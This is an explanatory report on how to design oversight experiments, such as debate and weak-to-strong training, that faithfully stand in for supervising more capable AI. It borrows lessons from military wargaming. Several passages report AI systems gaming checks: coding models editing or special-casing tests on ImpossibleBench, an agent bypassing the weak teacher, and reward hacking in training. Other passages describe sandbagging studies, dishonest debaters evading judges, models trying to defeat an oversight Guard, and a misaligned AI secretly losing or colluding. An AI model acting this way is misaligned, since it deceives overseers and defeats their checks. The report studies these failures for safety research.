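# Designing oversight experiments that faithfully stand in for real alignment problems

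## Oversight experiments and wargames: the background

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for a weaker supervisor to reliably judge or train a more capable AI system. Developers need such methods because they now train AI systems to give answers that people, or other AI models, rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives two examples of agents whose behaviour a human observer may be unable to judge: one that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

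Training on ratings from people who cannot check the work also rewards lazy and wrong answers that look good. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. A similar failure had already happened in a 3D simulator, where an AI agent learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip that the human rater saw.

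### Why nobody can score the supervision directly

One of the physics puzzles from that project illustrates the difficulty. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? Suppose one AI system answers "stays the same", another answers "falls", and a person who knows no physics has to choose between them. The system that answers "falls" can argue plausibly that the bubble takes up room under the water, so the level must drop when the ice melts and the air escapes. This argument is wrong because a floating cube displaces its own weight of water. The air in it weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills almost exactly the space that the cube took up below the surface.

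The layperson is the judge, the weaker person or model that must decide which answer or behaviour is right. Researchers can easily measure how well laypeople judge by giving the puzzle to fifty of them and counting how many of their verdicts match a physicist's answer.

If the puzzle were replaced with a question that no physicist can answer, and the AI systems knew more physics than anyone alive, the judge would still reach a verdict, but nobody could score it. Anyone who could score it could have supervised the AI without the method being tested. Consequences eventually show whether some verdicts were right, but oversight is meant to catch errors before then. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) identify another obstacle in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which is that systems broadly more able than people did not yet exist when they wrote. As models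 improve, that obstacle shrinks, but the inability to score verdicts becomes a bigger problem.

The target problem, the real situation that researchers want to learn about, is people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers can only run a proxy experiment, an artificial setup that they study instead. Bowman and colleagues, for instance, favour sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are and experts score the result afterwards.

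### Debate, consultancy and the answer key

Many proxy experiments in this field test debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. OpenAI hoped that each round would narrow a dispute too large for the judge to follow, until it came down to a claim small enough to check. In the ice-cube case, the honest system might press its opponent on whether a floating object pushes aside exactly its own weight of water, which a layperson could test with a kitchen scale and a full bowl.

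Barnes and colleagues used human debaters as stand-ins for capable AI systems and wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, or pretend not to understand it, and steer the debate away from the weak step in their argument.

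Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Our layperson might hear only from the system that says the level falls, and would have to spot its error unaided. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use is similar, since a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant must then defend something it would not otherwise assert. They let the model argue for its own answer instead, and debate still did better in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models. A report that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret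 without knowing how the consultant's answer was chosen.

To determine who won, experimenters need an answer key, which they hold back from the judge and use to score the experiment. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one answer that is clearly right to anyone who understands the problem, but several promising puzzles turned out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case for another answer. A question about slinkies (the coiled spring toys) posed a different problem. Videos showed plainly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation of why. Elasky and colleagues got their key from programming problems, where test cases determine whether an answer is correct, and from visual puzzles with a hidden solution grid.

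When the correct answers are known, the results look like those of any other experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in all, using pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is real, but it started from below the roughly 50% that guessing would score. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could still be due to chance.

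All these percentages concern questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers so that they could audit the judge, and they call it a hypothesis that the same mechanism carries over to domains without such checks.

### Wargames

Military planners have faced a similar lack of data for much longer. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) illustrate the problem with questions such as whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable and whether Russia will use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. There are no observations to go on, but someone must still decide. Planners have often responded by playing out the situation in a wargame.

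Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that moves no actual forces and in which events and the decisions of players on opposing sides affect each other. The players' decisions distinguish a wargame from a computer simulation that runs by itself. Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) adopts the same definition and calls war gaming inherently a method of research.

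By convention, the friendly side is called Blue and the opposing side Red. The controllers, called White, run the game. They enforce the rules, tell the players the results of their actions, and play the forces above and below the players in the chain of command. White usually plays the neutrals, called Green, and sometimes plays Red.

Goldblum and Reddie sort the uses of wargames into teaching, exploring a problem, and analysis, by which they mean collecting data to answer a specific question. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the US Department of Defense (DOD) uses wargames to inform decisions about plans, capabilities and ways of fighting. Some games involve a few people around a table for an afternoon, while a Navy game on logistics in May 2022 brought together more than 200 participants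 from over 40 organisations. GAO reports that the games the Navy played before the Second World War are considered instrumental to its victory in the Pacific.

### The ten elements and their counterparts

Wargames also go wrong, and professionals have documented how. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a report by the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) began by collecting remembered failures. The list had no theory behind it, so they turned to Perla's account of the seven elements of a game. They added infrastructure, culture and audience, and widened "players" to include controllers and observers, which gave them ten elements to check for faults.

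Their definitions are deliberately narrow. A healthy game is one that meets its objectives, and a pathology is the reason a game fails to meet them. Both definitions apply only when the objectives are "gameable", meaning that a game could realistically achieve them. A healthy game can therefore still do damage, for example by reinforcing a bad institutional habit. A game that fails at an impossible task has no pathology in this sense, because the fault lies with whoever set the task.

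Earlier work has already combined the two fields. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a wargame among its oversight experiments, in which AI models play an untrusted system, its monitor and a narrator who decides the outcome. According to the paper, role-playing such a conflict differs a good deal from the real thing. Epstein (2026) comes closest to a general transfer in *Thumb on the scale*, which matches eleven wargaming practices to failures in evaluations graded by an AI judge. However, it deals only with grading, and its test case has no correct answers, so the test cannot show which way of judging is more accurate. No established account applies the lessons of wargaming to oversight experiments as a whole. The pairings below are largely this report's own synthesis, and neither field has endorsed them.

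| Element | In a wargame | In an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the sponsor and designers want to learn or teach | The question about supervision, such as whether debate makes a layperson more accurate |
| Scenario | Opening situation, resources and goals of the players | The task as judge and AI systems meet it, including what counts as winning |
| Database | Mostly numerical facts about forces and terrain | The question set, any source texts, and the answer key |
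| Models | Tables or formulas that represent parts of reality, such as air combat | The stand-in for the capability gap (the difference in ability between supervisor and AI), such as a layperson or a smaller AI model |
| Rules and procedures | Order of play and method for deciding outcomes | Number of rounds, word limits, the judge's right to ask questions, the scoring rule |
| Infrastructure | Rooms, networks, general software | The judge's screen, and the software through which the AI models run |
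| Participants | Players, controllers, observers | Debaters or consultant, judge, experimenters |
| Analysis | Reconstruction of why players decided as they did | Accuracy against the key and against a baseline, plus a reading of the transcripts |
| Culture and environment | Service loyalties, career caution, national habits | What the research field rewards, and the habits that an AI model brings from its earlier training |
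| Audience | Sponsor, other agencies, Congress, the public | AI developers, funders and regulators who may rely on the result |

Some of these matches are closer than others. Culture, the wargame pathology in which a player's own background distorts the role, is a better match than it first appears. Carro and colleagues faced much the same problem with AI debaters that had been trained to be truthful. They had to add a rule requiring each debater to keep to its assigned line of reasoning, because otherwise the two might have drifted into saying the same thing in different words.

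The judge in a debate experiment does not fit a single wargame role. In the ice-cube debate the judge is Blue, since the experiment is about how well the judge does, and Red is the system that argues for the wrong answer. But Blue in a wargame knows who Red is, while the judge in the debates of Barnes and colleagues knows only that exactly one debater is trying to be truthful and helpful. The judge also decides which debater wins, which is White's job in a wargame. The judge is therefore both the player under study and an umpire, and the experimenters, who have the answer key, act as a second umpire over the judge. Faults that wargamers would look for separately in the player and the umpire may both occur in the judge.

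### Where the comparison is weak

Goldblum and Reddie observe that traditional wargames are generally played only once, with no control case, so each shows only one possible future. Experiments with AI players don't have that limit. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, compared with 507 from people. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who work with AI wargame players, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players. Much wargaming advice is about learning what one can from a single costly event, for instance by questioning the players before they forget why they acted. An experimenter who can rerun a debate with one thing changed needs that advice less.

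However, repeating an experiment does not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong number. Similarly, the results of a thousand debates before the same AI judge reflect that judge's biases, and finding them requires an outside check.

AI players can also train on the game itself. From the start, OpenAI proposed training debaters by self-play, the method that produced champion Go programs. Military players bring professional experience but usually play a given game only once. Weuve and colleagues say that outright cheating is rare in professional military games, but they warn that players keen to win may exploit a flaw in the design, and give the example of a naval officer. A person has to spot such a flaw during play. Training can repeat the same game thousands of times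 and reinforces whatever wins, so a loophole that no officer would have found can become an AI system's main strategy. The wargamers' experience therefore probably understates the danger of such exploits.

Oversight experiments have an advantage over wargames in that they can be scored against an answer key. A debate experiment, for example, yields a percentage, which is useful as long as nobody reads it as a measurement of the target problem. A wargame has no answer key, so Weuve and colleagues treat its analysis as closer to history than to science, good for raising issues but poor at proving anything.

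It is also unclear whether a game between machines is a wargame. Perla held that "without human players there may be a model, but there is no game." League and Dawson disagree, and want the definition to cover any decision-maker because AI will share in real decisions. Under the older definition, used here, two AI systems debating before an AI judge are not playing a wargame. The definition matters less than which lessons from wargaming apply. Much of the wargaming literature deals with players who get bored, play roles above their rank, or grow cautious because a superior is watching. Human judges may well behave in these ways. For AI players, League and Dawson list other problems, including answers that change with the wording of the prompt, confident made-up claims over long games, and false accounts of their own reasoning.

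## What it means for an experiment to be faithful

A proxy experiment is faithful for a stated question if its answer to that question would also hold in the target problem, so the same experiment can be faithful for some questions but not others. Suppose laypeople judge the ice-cube puzzle correctly more often after a debate than after a consultancy. This result is decent evidence that debate helps people who know no physics, much weaker evidence about how often a cleverer debater would fool them, and almost no evidence that a company could safely rely on debate.

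### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use these experiments to support claims of possibility, comparison, frequency and bounded risk.

A possibility claim is a claim that some failure can happen. One clear case is enough to support it, even from a contrived scenario, provided that it is a case of that failure. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) on this point. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous topics, and the models did so. The researchers presented this as a warning about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. But the models may simply have been following instructions. The result shows that a model can underperform when told to, and leaves open whether any model would do so unprompted.

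When an experiment compares two methods, its absolute numbers can be wrong as long as it ranks the methods correctly. If debate beats consultancy by ten points in the laboratory and by three in real use, the comparison was faithful. The comparison fails when the setup favours one of the methods. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against two other oversight methods for AI agents in real use. The evidence for one of those two, which scores each step of a model's work, comes mainly from mathematics and code, where single steps often have checkable answers.

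A frequency claim is a claim about how often something happens, so the situations in the experiment have to resemble the mix that occurs in real use. Matching that mix can take a lot of data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases to test whether simulated use could forecast how often models misbehave after launch. Its estimates still mainly represent part of the traffic, because the study left out business customers, the coding tool and programs that call the model directly.

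Collecting real incidents does not give a frequency either. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts from the social network X and found 698 incidents related to scheming. Dividing one number by the other would not give the rate of scheming, because people post the conversations that surprise them and the search itself used words associated with scheming. The incidents do show that such behaviour can occur outside experiments, including some that researchers had previously reported only from experiments.

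The most demanding claim is that a risk lies below some bound. If a model shows no failure in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.1% at that confidence level. The bound applies only to situations like those in the trials, and only if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

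Adding more experiments may add little evidence if they share a flaw. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. If each paper halves the odds of scheming and the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of about a thousand. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the odds may not fall at all, and nobody reading the papers one by one would notice the problem.

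### One benchmark, two verdicts

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a test of cheating by AI coding assistants, shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. It takes programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects, and alters the tests that check each solution so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. The models were told to follow the instructions, so any solution that passed was a cheat. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

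This experiment is faithful for the possibility claim. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version of SWE-bench. Similar cheating also happens in ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a developer who said an assistant had "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug.

The 76% would be a badly misleading estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of alteration. On a different LiveCodeBench version, its rate fell from 92% to 1% when the experimenters changed the wording of the prompt. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Estimating the rate in real use would also require knowing how often real tests contradict their instructions, because in the benchmark they always do.

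Comparisons between conditions carry over only partly. Stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks as well, but only from 66% to 54%, so the effect had the same direction but was smaller. Letting the model stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. A developer who had tested this option only on GPT-5 would have overestimated its effect on Claude.

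### The argument from proxy to target

When researchers conclude from an experiment that an oversight method will work in the target problem, they are arguing by analogy. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The method works in the proxy experiment.
2. The proxy shares with the target problem the features that decide whether the method works.
3. The features that the proxy lacks would not reverse the result.

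Each can fail separately, and research at Anthropic gives an unusually well-documented case. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weak one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong model for an AI that knows more than they do. The measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak teacher's score and a fully supervised strong model's score that a method closes:

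PGR = (method's score − weak teacher's score) / (fully supervised score − weak teacher's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days.

A method has succeeded in the proxy only if it produced the high score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that on mathematics tasks one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and then skipped the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. If it had accepted them, their high scores would have reflected a pattern in the dataset and would not have shown whether weak supervisors can train strong models.

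To judge whether the proxy shares the deciding features, researchers need some idea of why the method works. Wen and colleagues took the two best ideas that the agents had developed on a task of choosing between chat answers, and tested them on mathematics and code. The best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second idea relies heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code. The quality of those guesses is therefore a deciding feature, and anyone using this idea elsewhere has to check it.

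The researchers also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. They tested only one idea, in a fairly crude way, and they suspect that a better method of drawing out the model's preferences might have helped, so the result does not prove that the ideas fail at scale. Still, the change from a small open model to a commercial one is small compared with the change to an AI that knows more than anyone, and the earlier result did not clearly hold up even on the commercial model.

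The premise about missing features is the hardest to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests one such feature. Judges may assume that a system they know to be very capable is also right about the question in front of them, whereas experimenters often balance right and wrong answers so that they can study both. If a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, four out of five rejections are justified when 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong. When only 10 are wrong, the judge rejects 8 of those and 198 right ones, so about 96% of the rejections are mistakes. The judge may well start accepting answers without scrutiny, and a method that worked in the balanced experiment could stop working.

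Nobody can list every feature of the real problem that a proxy lacks, so it seems reasonable to ask critics to name a missing feature and explain how it would reverse the result. Experimenters can then add that feature and rerun the experiment. If critics name none, that is only mildly reassuring when the real problem involves abilities that no one has yet observed.

### The missing answer key

In all these experiments, the experimenters have an answer key, which the target problem lacks. This difference may seem harmless because the judge never sees the key. A layperson judging the ice-cube debate is in the same position whether or not a physicist knows the answer.

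The need for an answer key determines which questions an experiment can include. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, whereas deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the safety of another is fuzzy. They call the latter a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because human judgement about it is also systematically flawed. Oversight methods are needed most for these tasks, which are also the hardest to get an answer key for.

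Researchers sensibly choose problems where they can measure success. Wen and colleagues point out that their problem, unlike most alignment research, is "outcome-gradable". Anthropic says it chose the problem for its single objective measure and that most alignment problems are much less neat. In the later *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. The agents reduced all ten failures. On the seven for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The agents' fast progress on these measurable problems is poor evidence about the pace of progress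 on problems that lack a clear measure.

Tasks that are easy to score may behave differently under oversight because questions with clear answers probably have a clear decisive step more often than other questions do. This is only a tendency, since the slinky puzzle had a clear answer but no clear explanation. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a debate narrows down a fuzzy question, some of the narrower questions will also be fuzzy, and experts will disagree about them too. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is unclear how often that happens in alignment research.

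Training on human approval makes the difference larger, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Researchers can find these errors with the answer key in a proxy experiment, but in the target problem they stay hidden, and developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Some methods can partly substitute for an answer key. Besides sandwiching, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research questions that scientists settled only after the model's training data ends. These are attractive because they were once open to experts too, but they include only questions that someone managed to settle. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses a weaker kind of key, since an expert who cannot pick out the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the expert rules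 out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model will then be the excluded one a third of the time, so if the expert has excluded 10% of the model's answers, about 30% of them are wrong. This method still requires people who can reliably identify false answers.

None of this solves the basic problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe for training on easier tasks: nobody can directly measure whether performance carries over to the true task without being able to evaluate the true task. They suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or getting better at evaluating the true task, perhaps through scalable oversight. The second option is circular when the experiment is meant to test an oversight method.

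### What kind of knowledge a game gives

Wargamers have long worked without known correct answers to check their results against. Rubel treats knowledge as a simplified mental model that people build to solve problems, and counts it as valid if it matches the world well enough to help solve them. Players sometimes gain such knowledge directly from a game. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive, which was also true outside the game.

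Most of what people learn from a wargame is more conditional. Rubel calls it indicative, meaning that it points to possibilities and likely links between cause and effect. It can help a commander choose better, but it cannot predict how the war will go, because luck and many small events also affect how a good decision turns out. The wargaming scholar John Hanley, however, credits some games with predictive value. Both would accept that a game can be worth playing even if it doesn't produce a forecast.

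Rubel also warns against counting outcomes across games. He imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink, which looks like a pattern. In one game the designers wanted to test the ship's defences, but in the other the umpires sank ships on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports, so adding up the losses would be meaningless. Rubel recommends pooling what each game revealed about the problem, such as a flaw in a plan, and ignoring how many times it occurred. The same caution applies to combining cheating rates or judge accuracies from oversight experiments with different purposes.

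But some parts of a war game are real. Rubel notes that players who pass orders to each other over a network are actually communicating, even though the battle is simulated, and analysts can treat records of that communication as experimental data. Similarly, a human judge in a debate experiment really reads, doubts and decides. Findings about how people do this are more reliable than findings that depend on the AI's superior knowledge, which is simulated.

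How much a game can establish also depends on what is unknown about the problem. Rubel uses Hanley's five-grade scale of indeterminacy. The right-hand column below adds examples from oversight.

| Grade | What is unknown | Example from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that matters; engineering methods give the answer | Running a program against a complete set of tests |
| Statistical | The starting conditions, but with known probabilities | Picking a judge at random from a group with known error rates |
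| Stochastic | How events will unfold from a known start, as with dice | Rerunning a debate between models whose output varies by chance |
| Strategic | What two or more independent players will choose | A debate with fixed rules in which each side wants to win |
| Structural | Important elements of the problem itself | Supervising an AI of unknown goals and abilities on a question nobody can check |

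A typical debate experiment contains statistical, stochastic and strategic indeterminacy, and the target problem adds structural indeterminacy. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), Hanley notes that game theory requires knowledge of the players' tastes and beliefs. A debate experiment supplies these by telling each debater to win, but nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would want to win a given debate, secretly lose it on purpose or make a deal with its opponent.

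Experimenters can hardly avoid this substitution, but it affects how to read their statistics. A margin of error around the judges' accuracy accounts for random variation in which judges and questions were sampled, but not for the possibility that the target problem works differently, and a larger sample would not change that. For highly indeterminate problems, Hanley advises using analysis to eliminate options that cannot work, without expecting it to predict a single value.

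### Four meanings of validity

Social scientists have names for the different ways in which an experiment can fall short:

- **Internal validity:** the thing that the experimenter changed really caused the difference in the results.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures what its name promises.
- **External validity:** the result also holds for other people, tasks, models or settings.
- **Predictive validity:** scores on the test forecast what happens later in real use.

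Summerfield and colleagues draw a lesson about internal validity from the ape-language research of the 1970s. Herb Terrace had hoped to teach a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, but when he studied video recordings, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. To illustrate construct validity, Summerfield and colleagues describe a model that is told both to finish its task and to shut down. If it wavers, researchers may report that it resists being switched off. They would not be alarmed if it wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts, so the test may be measuring confusion over contradictory instructions.

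The uneven results across chat, mathematics and code concern external validity. On predictive validity, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites evidence that models do worse on realistic tasks than standard tests suggest.

Labels vary between fields. In the working group's report, Perla uses "internal validity" for what most researchers call construct validity. He describes a trade-off that also applies to oversight. Detailed models and expert players make a game a better picture of one particular situation, but the results then depend on those models and players. A looser game with a wider range of players may reveal more about how people in general decide during a conflict. He adds that getting the same result repeatedly is not enough, because something common to all the games may be causing it.

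Faithfulness mostly means having construct and external validity for one stated question. Good internal validity can make an unfaithful experiment more dangerous, because random assignment, a large sample and a narrow margin of error make a result look trustworthy whether or not the experiment resembles the problem the reader cares about. Similarly, Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest that the opposite of a valid, useful wargame is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker".

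### Easier or harder than the target

An imperfect proxy can still be informative if we know whether it is an easier or a harder test of the method than the target problem, because what a result implies depends on that difference.

| | Proxy easier than the target | Proxy harder than the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Method succeeds** | Weak support: the method may still fail in the target | Strong support: the method should also cope with the target |
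| **Method fails** | Strong evidence against the method, unless a fault in the setup caused the failure | Weak evidence against the method: it may still work in the target |

Free-form debate failed in the experiments of Barnes and colleagues, which looks like strong evidence against the method. If a dishonest human debater can avoid being caught by a motivated judge, a far more capable AI presumably can too.

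That test may not have been easier, though. The dishonest debater was less skilled than a future AI would be, which made the judge's task easier. But the honest debater was also less skilled, and a better one might have found an explanation that exposed the trick. One of the main questions in debate research is which debater gains more from extra ability, so researchers cannot assume the answer when they interpret the experiment.

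Most proxies are harder than the target problem in some ways and easier in others, and the balance can differ from method to method. Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on their small models, but they think the same approaches might work on more capable ones. The proxy may have been too hard for those approaches, while it was too easy for an idea that exploits a quirk of the dataset. The method that does better on the proxy could therefore do worse on the target problem.

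Experimenters can sometimes design an experiment so that they know which way a single feature biases the result. For example, they might give the dishonest debater more time and better sources than the honest one. If judges still do well, it cannot be because the dishonest debater lacked time or sources.

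## Choosing what to leave out

Every proxy experiment leaves out most of the target problem, much of it deliberately. Wargamers use the term distillation for leaving out parts of reality so that the question under study stands out. Rubel ranks games by how much reality they keep. Go and chess are at the bottom, because all they share with war is conflict. Detailed simulations are at the top, and distillations are in between. Strictly speaking, every game is a distillation, because a game that left nothing out would be an actual war. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke on something no game includes: "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under".

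Perla, Markowitz and Weuve (2005), in *Game-Based Experimentation for Research in Command and Control and Shared Situational Awareness*, suggest telling a distillation from an abstraction such as chess by whether people can easily describe the situation and the moves in real-world terms. A debate before a lay judge counts as a distillation because, in both the experiment and the target problem, someone with little knowledge is deciding which expert to believe. Perla and colleagues recommend abstractions and distillations for testing hypotheses, and distillations and simulations for showing that an idea works in practice.

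Rubel argues that a game should have as much fidelity as possible, but without factors that have no clear relation to its purpose and could mask what the designer wants to learn. He thinks too much detail does at least as much damage as leaving out something significant, because people can only learn what they notice. This is an experienced gamer's judgement rather than a measurement. He also assumes that the designer already knows which factors matter. That is easier when the purpose is narrow. A designer can cut a great deal from an experiment on whether a critic helps a layperson spot a wrong physics answer, but nearly any factor might matter in one on whether oversight will work.

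### Small games and what they miss

SCUDHunt, an online game from 2000, shows how leaving things out can make an experiment more useful. Perla, Markowitz and colleagues (2000) used it in *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness* to study what helps a scattered team form a common picture of events. Four players searched a grid of 25 featureless squares for three hidden missile launchers. Each controlled one or two sensors and recommended squares to strike. More overlap between their recommendations indicated a better shared picture. The players had little to do except pool information, so a good score was unlikely to reflect skill at some other part of the game.

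Six teams each played six games of SCUDHunt, one for each combination of three ways of communicating and two kinds of display. The order differed between teams so that practice would not favour one combination. Communication and display both had statistically significant effects, but voice did no better than text chat. The experiment took 36 games, which would be impractical with a large wargame. Other laboratories later reused SCUDHunt to study trust, leadership and training.

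Simple games are useful because they make causes clear and can be run many times, and debate experiments share both advantages. But a simple game can still produce muddled results. When the Naval War College used SCUDHunt in 2002 to compare styles of command, some players misunderstood the sensors or the display, and the internet connection was unreliable. Perla and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate the effects of command style from those of the players' confusion. Simplifying a game removes only the causes its designer knows about, so the designer still needs to check for others.

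A more serious objection is that an experiment may leave out the factor that decides the result. Most debate experiments, for instance, do not train the models to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) included this training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. This judge saw only the solution in the comparison condition, while in the debate condition it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model in training. The second copy earned reward when the judge rejected the solution.

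Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The two conditions had similar peaks, at 74.7% correct with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the remaining gap. Most of the benefit came later, when the solver without a critic got worse. An experiment that tested the models only before training would not have shown this benefit, nor would one that used the answer key to pick the best point in training, which developers can't do in the target problem because they have no key.

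A small omission can be safe in one experiment and unsafe in another. Elasky and colleagues, who tested models without training them, found that they could drop the rebuttal rounds from a debate with no measurable loss, because a single critique gave the judge almost all the help. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage from a rebuttal with their usual judge. But when they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, a rebuttal round kept its verdicts more accurate during training. The first result therefore doesn't justify leaving out rebuttals when the judge is weaker, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

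The usual reply to this objection is to run several small games and restore one factor at a time. Elizabeth Bartels, a wargame researcher, recommends something similar in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016). She would replace one big game that tries to do everything with smaller games, studies and exercises, and combine their results. But uncoordinated events can give contradictory results, and factors may matter only in combination. One large game can also leave out something important. The Naval War College's Global game in 2000 was about as detailed as wargames get, and it led to the judgement that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who watched it, considers that judgement invalid. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions that let the military players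 strike first, so the game didn't model a government that takes its time.

### Four oversight games at the same gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, from a group at MIT, shows how much can depend on the choice of game. It uses four games to study how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one as the capability gap grows. In each, a model called the Guard tries to maintain oversight and a model called Houdini tries to defeat it.

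The paper measures skill with Elo scores, the rating system from chess. If the Guard has score *G* and Houdini has score *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. If Houdini is 200 points ahead, it is about 24%, and at 400 points about 9%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 points to both scores doesn't change the chance.

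Each model has a general score, which the paper takes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. For each game it also has a score as Guard and another as Houdini, which the paper works out from wins and losses. A lead of 400 points in general ability need not be a lead of 400 points in a particular game. The paper proposes that skill at a game, *E*, depends on general ability, *g*, in three stretches:

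- below a threshold *g₁*, the model cannot really play, and *E* stays at a floor *E₁*;
- between *g₁* and a second threshold *g₂*, skill rises in a straight line, *E* = *E₁* + *α*(*g* − *g₁*);
- above *g₂*, the model has nothing left to gain, and *E* stays at a ceiling.

The slope *α* is the number of points of skill at the game a model gains for each point of general ability. If it is 0.5, a model that gains 200 points of general ability gains 100 points of skill at the game.

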